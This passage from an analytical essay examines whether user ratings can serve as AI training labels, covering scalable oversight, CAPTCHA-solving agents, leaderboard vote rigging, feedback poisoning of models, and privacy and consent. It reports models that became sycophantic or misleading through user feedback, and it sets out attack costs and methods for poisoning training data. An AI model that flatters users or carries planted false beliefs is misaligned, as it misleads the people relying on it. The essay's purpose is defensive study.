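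They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They corrected only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, and nobody has shown how much of its result would remain after a correction.

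Wen and colleagues said that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often lack information too. That seems a weak model of paid annotation, since a developer who pays for labels can make sure that the labellers and the reward model see the source. It describes ordinary users better. Someone who asks for a summary of a report usually hasn't read the report, so their thumbs-up depends on how the summary sounds. Chandna and colleagues similarly doubt that we can learn much from the experiment about training on annotators' feedback, but accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, as the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users suggests.

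In the corrected run, a reward model trained on general human preferences favoured correct answers once it could read the passage. Developers who train on user labels should therefore give the reward model the documents and logs that the user didn't read.

### Thirty seconds to judge 27 hours of work

Wen's evaluators had ten minutes to judge a short program, but agents now finish much larger jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours for public models.

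In the study with the invoice example, people spent a median of 33 seconds on the most detailed permission prompt. A user who spends 33 seconds checking a job that would take an expert 27 hours is using about a three-thousandth of the expert's time. Checking work is often faster than doing it, but rarely 3,000 times faster unless a program does the checking.

The 27-hour figure is imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put this one anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that for tasks models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. But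 even dividing 27 hours by 33 leaves about 50 minutes, which is still about 90 times as long as the user's glance.

METR measures time horizons mostly on tasks that a program can score, where developers need users' opinions least. Models do worse where no program can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So human judgement is still most valuable on open-ended work, which is also the work a passing user is least able to check quickly.

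### One fault in a million

Even when some users can recognize a fault, too few may report it for the fault to be noticed. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million interactions a day, and one in a million contains a serious fault. If users report 1% of the faults and wrongly report one in 10,000 of the other interactions, the developer will receive about one correct report a day among 10,000 wrong ones.

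| Each day | Number |
|---|---|
| Interactions | 100,000,000 |
| Serious faults | 100 |
| Serious faults that users report | 1 |
| Sound interactions that users wrongly report | About 10,000 |

The developer gets one true report a day among about 10,000 false ones. If staff spent ten minutes on each report, finding that one fault would take more than 200 people working full time. Checking the reports would still be more efficient than checking a random sample of interactions, because about one in 10,000 reports is true, while only one in a million interactions contains a fault.

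An AI monitor could filter the user reports. If it kept 90% of true reports and 1% of false ones, about 100 reports a day would remain, which two or three people could read. They would find a fault on nine days out of ten, but would miss the other 99 daily faults because users don't report them. Running the same monitor on all 100 million interactions would catch 90 faults a day, but would also raise a million false alarms. User reports are therefore useful for finding examples of a fault, which staff can then use to build a more precise monitor.

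The total number of reports would be almost useless for telling whether the problem was getting worse. Chance alone would make a total of 10,000 independent reports vary by about 100 from day to day, while a doubling of serious faults would add only one. The smallest rise that would stand out on a single day is roughly 200 reports, and serious faults would have to become about 200 times as common to cause it.

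The 1% reporting rate also averages over very different faults. Users might report half of the answers that insult them and none of the ones that leak a customer list without their noticing. In that case, collecting more reports would give the developer more examples of insults but still none of leaks.

### Splitting the work into pieces

reCAPTCHA made a page easy to check by splitting it into words. Several methods of scalable oversight do something similar with AI's work, asking people to judge small parts of a job they couldn't judge as a whole.

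Part of a long job may not make sense by itself the way a word on a page does. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. On a shop's website, each file might look fine on its own even though two of them charge the customer for the same order, so the customer pays twice.

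*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that some of the pieces will still be hard to judge. Its example is a safety assessment of a new AI system, where one question is how much a certain experiment reveals about whether the system is scheming, and experts may disagree about this too. Splitting is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole. But the separate checks can share errors, as labellers do, and treating them as independent makes the overall assessment overconfident.

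The most promising recent version comes from *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, in which specialists only have to rule answers out. Its estimate of a model's accuracy works as follows. Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers and the specialists' labels rule out one of the wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, its answer is the ruled-out one with probability $1/(K-1)$. If $m$ is the share of all questions on which the model chose the ruled-out answer, then

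$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)\,m$$

With four options and a match on 10% of questions, the model is right 70% of the time, although nobody identified a correct answer. This estimate is less precise than one from ordinary right-or-wrong labels, so the developer in this example needs about four times as many labels to reach the same precision.

Everyday users are unlikely to rule out an answer at random, as the formula requires. They would reject obviously wrong options, which a good model seldom picks, and leave the tempting ones. The model's answer would then match the ruled-out one too rarely, and the formula would overestimate the model's accuracy.

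### AI critics

Another approach is to have a second AI point out likely errors, in the hope that confirming an error is easier than finding it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early experiment in which people who questioned an unreliable AI assistant answered hard questions better than either people or the assistant did alone.

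*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reanalysed those data and found a simpler explanation for part of the gain. On factual questions, people who talked to the assistant for longer were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and trusting the assistant when they didn't, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

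Recchia and colleagues then ran a more demanding test, paying 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also got a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts had confirmed that at least one item on the list was likely to lead towards the right answer.

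The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. They would have done just as well by accepting every answer, since GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Doing research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 is old now, and a current model would write better guidance. It would also make fewer and subtler mistakes, so people would have more reason to trust it and less chance of noticing when it was wrong.

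In an earlier study with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that showing arguments for both answers helped people when the AI was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. Showing both arguments could still be worthwhile in safety work, where the rare errors matter most.

Critics seem more useful to experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists who assessed reviews of papers in their own fields credited AI reviewers with important points that every human reviewer had missed. One of them found the AI very good on technical matters but said the human reviews had points that come only from years of experience. An expert can tell whether such a criticism is right, but the shop owner, told that the payment code has a "race condition", can only decide whether to believe it. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second AI acts as a critic in everyday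 conversations and privately warns users when the first may be manipulating them. The second AI can only advise, so users still have to decide which AI to believe.

Developers can also train a model to do work that is easier to check. Leike described an experiment in which OpenAI trained one model to solve school math problems correctly, another to get wrong solutions accepted, and a small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem got better and faster at spotting wrong solutions. They got worse at it when OpenAI trained a model only to be correct. But the model trained to produce easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than it could have, and school math problems are very different from a 27-hour software project.

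### Waiting to see what happens

A user who lacks the skill or time to judge a piece of work may still learn from the outcome whether it did its job, and sometimes discover what they had missed. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Such remarks are unusually good by-product labels because the users had seen the consequences.

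They are also easy to miss. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could see regret only when the user returned to that conversation.

Outcomes also arrive late. The study that found more bug fixes in agent-written code followed the code for 180 days. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will complete tasks about three times as long by the time such a label arrives. The developer will have replaced the model that wrote the code, so the label can help test or train its successors but can't protect the people who used it. Waiting for the outcome is also sometimes unacceptable. Leike's example is whether an agent's actions harmed anyone, because finding out this way means risking the harm.

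### Written principles in place of users

The last alternative is to replace the user's verdict with an AI judge's. The developer writes down principles, the judge picks which of two answers follows them better, and its choices train the reward model. This addresses all four failures to some extent. The judge's training may cover subjects the user doesn't know, it has time to read the agent's whole log, and a principle can protect people who aren't in the conversation.

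This method's weakness is that the judge may not apply the principles well. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did little to discourage replies that could undermine users' judgement. A principle about this particular behaviour might work better than those three very general aims. But someone has to notice the behaviour first, and user complaints are one way to do so.

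The experiments with withheld complaints showed that AI judges also miss faults in polished answers. Developers can't count on a strong model to correct for mistakes in its training labels either. Leike's team at OpenAI trained large models on labels from smaller ones. The large models did noticeably better than the smaller ones on ordinary language tasks, but hardly better at predicting which answers people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that training on human labels will stop working once models are more capable than the labellers, though he noted that people differ from small models.

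### What only the user knows

The developer can't learn what the user meant from any of these alternatives. The shop owner knows that the shop delivers only within the city, that half of its customers pay in cash when they collect, and whether last week's orders arrived. A security expert or an AI judge reading the same code wouldn't know any of this. METR similarly notes that its own tests supply everything needed for the task, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the project.

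People contribute most when they know something the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. When the people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. As models improve, fewer users will know more than the AI about contract law or surgery. Users will still know more about their own intentions and circumstances, unless they have already told the AI everything relevant.

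A developer should therefore ask the owner whether the orders arrived and whether the site does what they wanted, and use tests, experts and other models to judge the payment code. A single thumbs-up combines these questions. A "yes" to the first two is a reliable label even if the code has many flaws, as long as nobody counts it as approval of the code.

The AI can influence even this knowledge. Sharma and colleagues describe users who let Claude make value judgements for them, asking it what to think of a partner or what to do next. If the developer later asks such users whether they got what they wanted, their answers may partly reflect Claude's judgement. It is safer to record what users want before the AI responds and compare the result with that.

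## Hostile and automated participants

Some participants give false labels on purpose or don't care whether their labels are true, unlike a shop owner who approves faulty payment code by mistake. Pranksters want a result they can laugh at. Companies and political groups may want a model to rank higher or to repeat a claim that helps them. Paid answerers type whatever gets a customer past a test. Any of these groups can use programs that pose as people, and so can someone who only wants free use of a service. Motive limits how much someone will spend on an attack, which matters because most defences work by making attacks more expensive.

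### Pranksters and the one-in-10<sup>15</sup> estimate

Von Ahn and colleagues considered the danger that someone would fill reCAPTCHA's database with bogus answers. A false reading could become a control word only if the first three people to see the scanned word all typed the same false answer, and each also typed a different control word correctly. There were more than 100,000 control words, so the chance of guessing three of them was

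$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{10^{15}}$$

The calculation behind the claim that the attack was infeasible assumes a program that guesses at random. If three people agreed on a false answer and then saw the same scanned word, all three would pass about 89% of the time at reCAPTCHA's usual pass rate. reCAPTCHA's real protection was that it chose which of its enormous number of visitors saw each word.

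*moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), a post on the blog Music Machinery, describes how pranksters tested that protection while rigging *Time* magazine's 2009 online poll of influential people. When *Time* added reCAPTCHA, their voting programs stopped working. They then planned to type the control word correctly and enter the same obscene word for every unknown one. If enough scanned words ended up with that label, a program could pass the test by typing it.

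Von Ahn replied that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million tests a week, while the group had submitted about 200,000. He estimated that the group would have needed at least 100 times as many to have any effect, and would then have run into other filters. Von Ahn was defending his own system, but the arithmetic supports him. Even if all 200,000 answers had arrived in one week with the false word, they would have made up 0.05% of the total. The first three answers to a scanned word would all have been false for about one word in 8 billion. With 100 times as many false answers, or 5% of the total, this would have happened for one word in 8,000, corrupting roughly 18,000 words a week.

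Smaller schemes don't have this protection. At its peak the group, which had a core of about a dozen people, typed 200 answers a minute, so it could match 10,000 honest labels in 50 minutes. It also eventually won the poll by typing the tests by hand.

### Paid answerers

People can pay others to solve CAPTCHAs for them. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied this market by buying from eight services and signing up as workers at two sites. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs. Workers, many of them in China, India and other low-wage countries, often earned 50 to 75 cents per thousand, down from as much as $10 in 2007. Most services answered correctly 86% to 89% of the time, and the median answer took 14 seconds, about as long as an ordinary visitor needed.

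The largest service solved up to 41 tests a second without reaching its limit, which implies that at least 400 to 500 people were working at once. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 program for solving the tests with 30% accuracy would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than hiring people, and reCAPTCHA's operators usually changed the test long before that.

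At $1 per thousand, the 20 million answers von Ahn thought necessary would have cost about $20,000, and the largest service could have typed them in under six days. reCAPTCHA's labels were therefore safe partly because misspelling words from old newspapers wasn't worth $20,000 to anyone.

Paid solvers may even have helped reCAPTCHA transcribe text. reCAPTCHA supplied 38% of the tests at one of the two sites where they worked, and a worker who couldn't tell which word was the control had to type both correctly. Payment is more dangerous when the label is an opinion, because there is no control word and the customer can tell workers which opinion to give.

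### Programs posing as people

AI agents now pass many CAPTCHAs without human help. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models from 2025 on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer agents on ten types of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%, and all three read distorted text perfectly. Scores fell when the test also checked whether the agent's clicks and movements matched its answer. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported that GPT-6 had completed all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs (*GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码*).

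Agents still fail some tests unexpectedly. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a powerful Claude model that had to pick the odd shape out and reconsidered the pictures for so long that the test expired. Designers can exploit such weaknesses. *COGNITION* (2025) reports that adding precise positioning and implicit counting cut leading models' success from over 95% to zero. But harder tests also shut out people. 爱范儿 cites a 2023 study in which people solved 50% to 85% of common tests, while programs in published attacks had solved 85% to 100%.

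A CAPTCHA no longer shows that the ratings collected behind it come from humans. Some automated raters won't be hostile. A person may send an agent to do a job on a website, and the agent may answer a feedback question along the way. A program built to get free access to models might vote at random to move on. Random votes make models look more alike. If people prefer one model to another 75% of the time and a fifth of the votes are random, the measured preference falls to 70% and the gap between the models' scores shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85.

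Automated votes do more damage when they consistently favour the same thing. A thousand copies of one model provide little more information than one copy, but because they agree with one another, methods that infer reliability from agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, could rate them as the best labellers in the dataset.

### People with a stake in the result

Companies use their Arena rank to market their models, so some people have a commercial reason to cheat. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an anonymous answer. They then used real voting records to simulate what it would take to move a model to first place.

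| Model's starting rank | False votes needed | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 4th | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| 5th | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker needs far more requests than votes because the site picks the models and seldom picks the one the attacker cares about. Huang and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about $440 in total if the site had no defences. Arena has always had some, and the researchers warned its developers in August 2024 and worked with them on further defences. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank. They tested several defences and concluded that the problem needed more work.

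Even when every vote is honest, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 ratings, or 0.003%, changed the top model. In both of those votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The result shows how close the leading models were, but not how hard an attack would be, because the researchers picked the two most influential votes after the fact, which an attacker can't do.

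False feedback used in training can affect more people than a false ranking, because it can change what a model tells everyone. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who could only send requests and vote answers up or down. They trained small open models on a mixture of these votes and ordinary feedback. The models became much more likely to choose false statements about invented animals and financial news, and to choose insecure code over secure code. With 100 false votes among about 10,000 honest ones, a model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training.

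In most of these tests, the models chose between two given answers. When they answered freely, the false claims seldom appeared unless false votes were very numerous. Even when half of 10,000 votes were false, the claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of free answers when 200 of 2,000 votes were false. Commercial developers may also have safeguards that the experiment lacked.

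The number of false votes mattered more than their share of the total. In reCAPTCHA, honest visitors outvoted pranksters because both groups were shown the same words. But someone who rates a recipe or a cover letter does nothing to correct a false vote about an obscure company. A developer with a hundred million honest ratings could still be vulnerable on a subject that almost no one but the attackers rates.

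### Accounts, rate limits and proof of personhood

Huang and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{preparation}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, $m$ is the maximum allowed per account, and the $c$ terms are the prices of an account, an action and the initial preparation. Moving a model from fifth place to first takes 206,000 requests. With a limit of 100 requests per account, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts.

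Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive to obtain, but most honest users already have an email address or phone number, so they spend almost nothing. They lose some anonymity, however, and Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they have to identify themselves. For example, someone who would ask an anonymous chatbot about an illness may not ask if they have to log in, and the developer then gets fewer labels on medical answers.

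Rate limits lower $m$, but they are hard to set because keen users look a little like attackers. Huang and colleagues suggest starting from the number of requests an ordinary user makes, such as the median, but half of honest users are at or above the median. A higher limit would affect fewer honest users but let each false account do more.

Requiring a CAPTCHA for each action gives little protection for the time it takes honest users. At 2010 prices, solving one for each of the 206,000 requests would cost an attacker about $206. If Arena's honest visitors spent 13 seconds on a CAPTCHA before each of their roughly 3,800 daily votes, they would lose nearly 14 hours a day in total. Giving less weight to requests that someone has used before works better. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would raise an attacker's cost to about $2.20 per action, or about $450,000 for the same attack. But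 honest people also repeat popular questions, and those votes would count for less. This defence also does little against a company that can recognise its own model's writing.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each person exactly one credential, for example after checking an identity document or scanning an iris. That would make extra accounts much more expensive to get, but it would also burden honest users more than any other defence here. The issuer has to establish that each person is unique, which usually means handling sensitive data, and people without the right documents may be left out. Cryptography can let a website confirm that a visitor holds a credential without learning whose it is, but the user still has to trust the issuer, and the conversation itself may identify them. A credential also doesn't prove that its owner gave the rating, because people can sell or lend theirs,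 as the workers in Motoyama's study sold their typing, or hand the task to an agent.

Giving up anonymity seems too much to ask of someone who is only giving a chatbot a thumbs-up. It is easier to justify for a small panel of volunteers whose votes decide something important.

### Limits on one person's influence

A developer can instead accept everyone's feedback and limit how much any one person's counts. Because the number of false ratings matters more than their share, the limit should apply to each subject separately. If a round of training uses at most five ratings per account on a narrow subject, someone who wants to add 100 false ratings needs 20 accounts.

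A softer rule gives each account a total weight equal to the square root of its number of ratings, so 100 ratings from one account count as 10. But 100 accounts with one rating each still count as 100, so limits like these work only as well as the system that stops people from opening extra accounts.

Among honest users, a limit on reports per person affects experts most. If a pharmacist reports 50 wrong doses, a limit of five discards 45 valuable reports. The developer should send the reports above the limit to a reviewer and keep them out of automatic training until the reviewer has checked each dose.

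Rankings can be defended with almost no extra effort from users. The MIT and IBM method finds the most influential votes among 50,000 in under three minutes on a laptop. A site could run it before each update and declare a tie whenever a handful of votes would change the order. The table would be less exciting to readers, but an attacker would have to create a clear lead to change the order.

### Control items against people who know about them

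A hostile participant can answer control items correctly and lie about everything else, as the pranksters planned to do with reCAPTCHA. They also wrote guidelines for guessing which word was the control. Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, said that typing only one word was "marginally effective" because people were not very good at telling the control word from the other one.

Planted test questions need to look like real ones, and some should cover the subjects where a participant would gain most by lying. Even so, a participant who lies about one subject in a thousand will pass nearly all of them. A good record on test questions shows that someone can judge well, but it shouldn't exempt their ratings from other checks. If one question in 20 is a test, honest users do about 5% more work for the same number of useful labels, and some will resent being tested.

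### Spotting coordinated behaviour

False votes may look normal one by one and strange together. Huang and colleagues propose comparing a user's whole record with what honest users would be expected to do:

$$T = -2 \ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{honest})$$

where $x_i$ is the user's $i$-th choice. The less likely the record, the higher $T$. If honest people prefer a certain weak model to stronger ones 20% of the time, a user who does so ten times out of ten has a record with a probability of about one in 10 million. The site simulates many honest users and flags anyone whose $T$ is higher than 99% of theirs.

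In Huang and colleagues' simulations, this method caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model wasn't involved. It missed attackers who followed the public ranking in those cases, because their votes looked like everyone else's. The proposed remedy is to publish a slightly inaccurate ranking, so that anyone who copies it also copies its errors, which the site can look for. Adding more noise catches more attackers but makes the ranking less accurate for every honest reader.

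Tests that detect attackers also flag honest users. Suppose 100,000 honest users and 100 attackers vote, and a test flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the honest users. It will flag 90 attackers and 1,000 honest users, so only about 8% of those flagged will be attackers. The honest ones will tend to be people with unusual tastes or needs, such as speakers of a language that most models handle badly, and a developer has good reason to want their opinions. Reducing the weight of flagged votes until someone has reviewed them is fairer than banning the users.

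To detect coordinated manipulation of chatbot feedback, a developer can look for many similar ratings on one narrow subject in a short time, especially from new accounts. But a real fault in the chatbot produces much the same pattern. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, thousands of people could have had the same complaint on the same weekend. A filter that deleted every such burst of ratings would delete some of the clearest warnings a developer gets. The filter should instead flag the ratings for review and keep them out of training in the meantime.

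### Delay and review

Delaying the use of feedback gives staff time to notice such patterns and makes it harder for attackers to connect their votes to any visible result. But it conflicts with on-policy training, which relies on reactions to the current model. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves hardly any time for people to inspect the data, while a week's delay would mean training on reactions to a version replaced long ago. Honest users would also wait longer for the faults they reported to be fixed. A sensible compromise is to use feedback on style or layout quickly and delay anything that would teach the model a fact, a security practice or an opinion about a company or politician.

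Reviewing a random sample is not enough. If 100 of 10,000 ratings are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but a reviewer who sees a single odd vote will probably take it for a mistake. Sorting the ratings by subject makes the same 100 votes easy to notice. Where the answer is a matter of fact, the reviewer should check it against a reliable source, because all the votes on an obscure subject may have come from one person. These reviews reduce honest users' privacy, since somebody has to read the conversations. Reviewers can often start with a summary of the subject and open a full conversation only if the summary looks suspicious.

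### Tests that trigger a rollback

Some false feedback will get through, so developers need to test each new version and be ready to withdraw it. General ability tests are poor at detecting this damage. In Hillel and colleagues' main experiments, scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) had already found that corrupted preference data could change the opinions a model expressed about particular subjects, with little sign of it in the reward model's evaluation scores. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 5% of the data in that work was corrupted.

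A better test is to ask the old and new versions the same questions about every subject on which feedback has recently surged, and have someone check any answer that changed. Developers can also run security scanners on code from both versions. They should decide in advance what result will trigger a rollback, since OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how easily good overall numbers can outweigh a vague worry. A rollback also takes real improvements away from honest users, and those who had got used to the new version have to adjust again.

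Restoring an earlier version doesn't remove the cause of the damage. According to Music Machinery's *Inside the precision hack* (2009), *Time* deleted millions of false votes during its poll and apparently restored an earlier state from a backup, but the pranksters adapted their programs and carried on. When a developer restores an earlier version of a model, the false ratings stay in the training data, and the next version will be trained on them again unless the developer can find and delete them. That requires a record of which account gave each rating and which versions were trained on it, so feedback that can be withdrawn can't be fully anonymous.

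## What users are told and whether they can refuse

Keeping a record of who gave each rating reduces users' privacy. This hardly mattered for reCAPTCHA, because a word copied from an old newspaper reveals nothing about the person typing it. But a rating of a chatbot's answer is of little use without the question and the answer, so a company that wants by-product labels from chats has to collect the chats too. A user's question may describe an illness or a quarrel with an employer.

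What a user has agreed to depends on what the company chooses to collect and for what purpose, what happens if the user does nothing, who reads the chats, how long the company keeps them, and whether it lets the user withdraw them after training.

### Three companies' settings

Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). OpenAI may train on people's chats and coding tasks unless they opt out, as described in its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* permits training on chats and coding sessions if the user has chosen to allow it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to the Keep activity setting, which also saves chat history.

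| Consumer accounts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the training setting is on | Yes, if Keep activity is on |
| Private mode | No training; may keep a copy for 30 days | No training | No training; keeps chats for 72 hours |
| What a rating can hand over after the user has refused training | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats |
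| How long the company keeps chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions | Up to 5 years if the user allows training | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them |
| What continues after the user refuses training | Staff access for abuse, support and legal matters | Training of safety models on flagged chats | Human review for safety; creation of anonymised data |

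Users who refuse at Google lose more than the table shows. Turning Keep activity off also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace and stops it from carrying out tasks in a remote browser. Someone who wants a Gemini agent to work through their email therefore has to let Google train on the chats. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate setting for training.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on chats unless users reported them or opted in, or safety systems flagged them. Anthropic changed this in August 2025, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) classes the new terms as opt-out because they permit training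 unless the user turns it off, while Anthropic's help page describes training as something users "choose to allow". Both descriptions can fit a screen that people must click through to get back to work. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, so an accepted pop-up is weak evidence that the user read it.

### What a thumbs-down sends

Suppose a user who has opted out of training asks a chatbot about a custody dispute, then asks it to convert a recipe in the same conversation and presses thumbs-down because the answer is wrong. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, including the custody dispute. Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, and may use the feedback for research or training after removing the link to the user's ID. The same storage rule applies to Anthropic's business accounts, even though the company does not train on their ordinary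 chats by default.

When a user submits feedback with Keep activity off, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, so a complaint about one chat can include others. Google collects all the content in those chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps, so a complaint about a bad email summary could send the email itself to Google's reviewers. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the conversation.

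A reviewer does need some context, but nobody needs to read about a custody dispute to check a conversion of cups to grams.

Pressing the button (explicit feedback) can release the whole conversation for training. If the person had typed "that's wrong" instead (implicit feedback), the message would have stayed under the general setting and out of training. Users might expect the opposite, because a click seems like a smaller action than writing a message.

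### The people who read the chats

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents and real prompts that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. The contractors don't see usernames. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, they can see a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user above the prompt, which sometimes includes what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

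OpenAI first runs the text through Privacy Filter, a program that removes personal information. OpenAI (2025) says it can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. As Constantin notes, the company also admits that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. This is a serious limit for chats. "I'm the only midwife on the island" contains no name, number or address, but anyone who knows the island could identify the writer.

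Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think users knew people might read their chats. Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told users this. OpenAI did not answer before the article was published, but afterwards it pointed to a help page. By December 2026, OpenAI's help pages listed four reasons authorised staff and contractors might read chats: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving models (unless the user has opted out). OpenAI logs each access.

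Other companies also commonly have people read users' chats. Google discloses this in its main privacy notice and asks users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Its reviewers look for answers that are poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company limits access to a small number of people involved in training and separates the chats from user IDs before they see them.

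All three companies advise users to be careful with sensitive information. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because a person can't get help with a medical symptom without describing it.

Stopping human review would also make the labels worse. The documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, and thumbs ratings probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic. A developer that relies on users' ratings needs somebody else to check them, and that person has to read the conversations.

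### Withdrawing a chat after training

A user who changes their mind can stop some later uses of their data. If they turn off Anthropic's training setting, Anthropic won't use their old or new chats in future training. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already in progress. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations after a user opts out.

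The companies can delete a stored chat, but the only sure way to remove its influence from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. Training on a conversation makes tiny changes to an enormous number of weights, and later training builds on those changes. Fast training also leaves users little time to change their minds. With a five-hour cycle like the one Cursor used for Composer, a session that a user regretted the next morning could already have influenced one or two released versions.

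Separating chats from accounts hides users' identities from reviewers, but it also makes the chats harder to delete. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. If the user later deletes their history, Google still keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years because they are no longer connected to the account. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already de-identified.

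### New uses for old labels

Even a user who reads the terms carefully agrees only to what the company plans at the time. reCAPTCHA began by having people transcribe old books and newspapers, but from 2012 Google used it to read house numbers photographed for Street View, then to label pictures. Visitors who were happy to help preserve old books couldn't refuse to help improve Google's maps, because they had to pass the test to reach the website. The new purpose did little harm to their privacy, since their answers still revealed almost nothing about them.

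In 2020 Niantic, which then ran Pokémon Go, began inviting players to film real places, such as statues and murals, in return for rewards in the game. Scanning was optional, and Niantic presented it as a way to build 3D maps for augmented reality. In November 2024 the company announced that it was using the scans to train a "large geospatial model", which would help machines, including robots, interpret physical places. It stressed that walking around while playing did not train the model. Niantic sold the game in 2025 and moved the mapping technology into a new company, Niantic Spatial, which has since applied it to delivery robots.

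These players had more choice than reCAPTCHA's visitors. Scanning was a separate, optional step, and they knew they were making maps. But agreeing to improve a game is different from agreeing to help guide another company's robots, and by the time robots were involved, the company that held the scans no longer ran the game.

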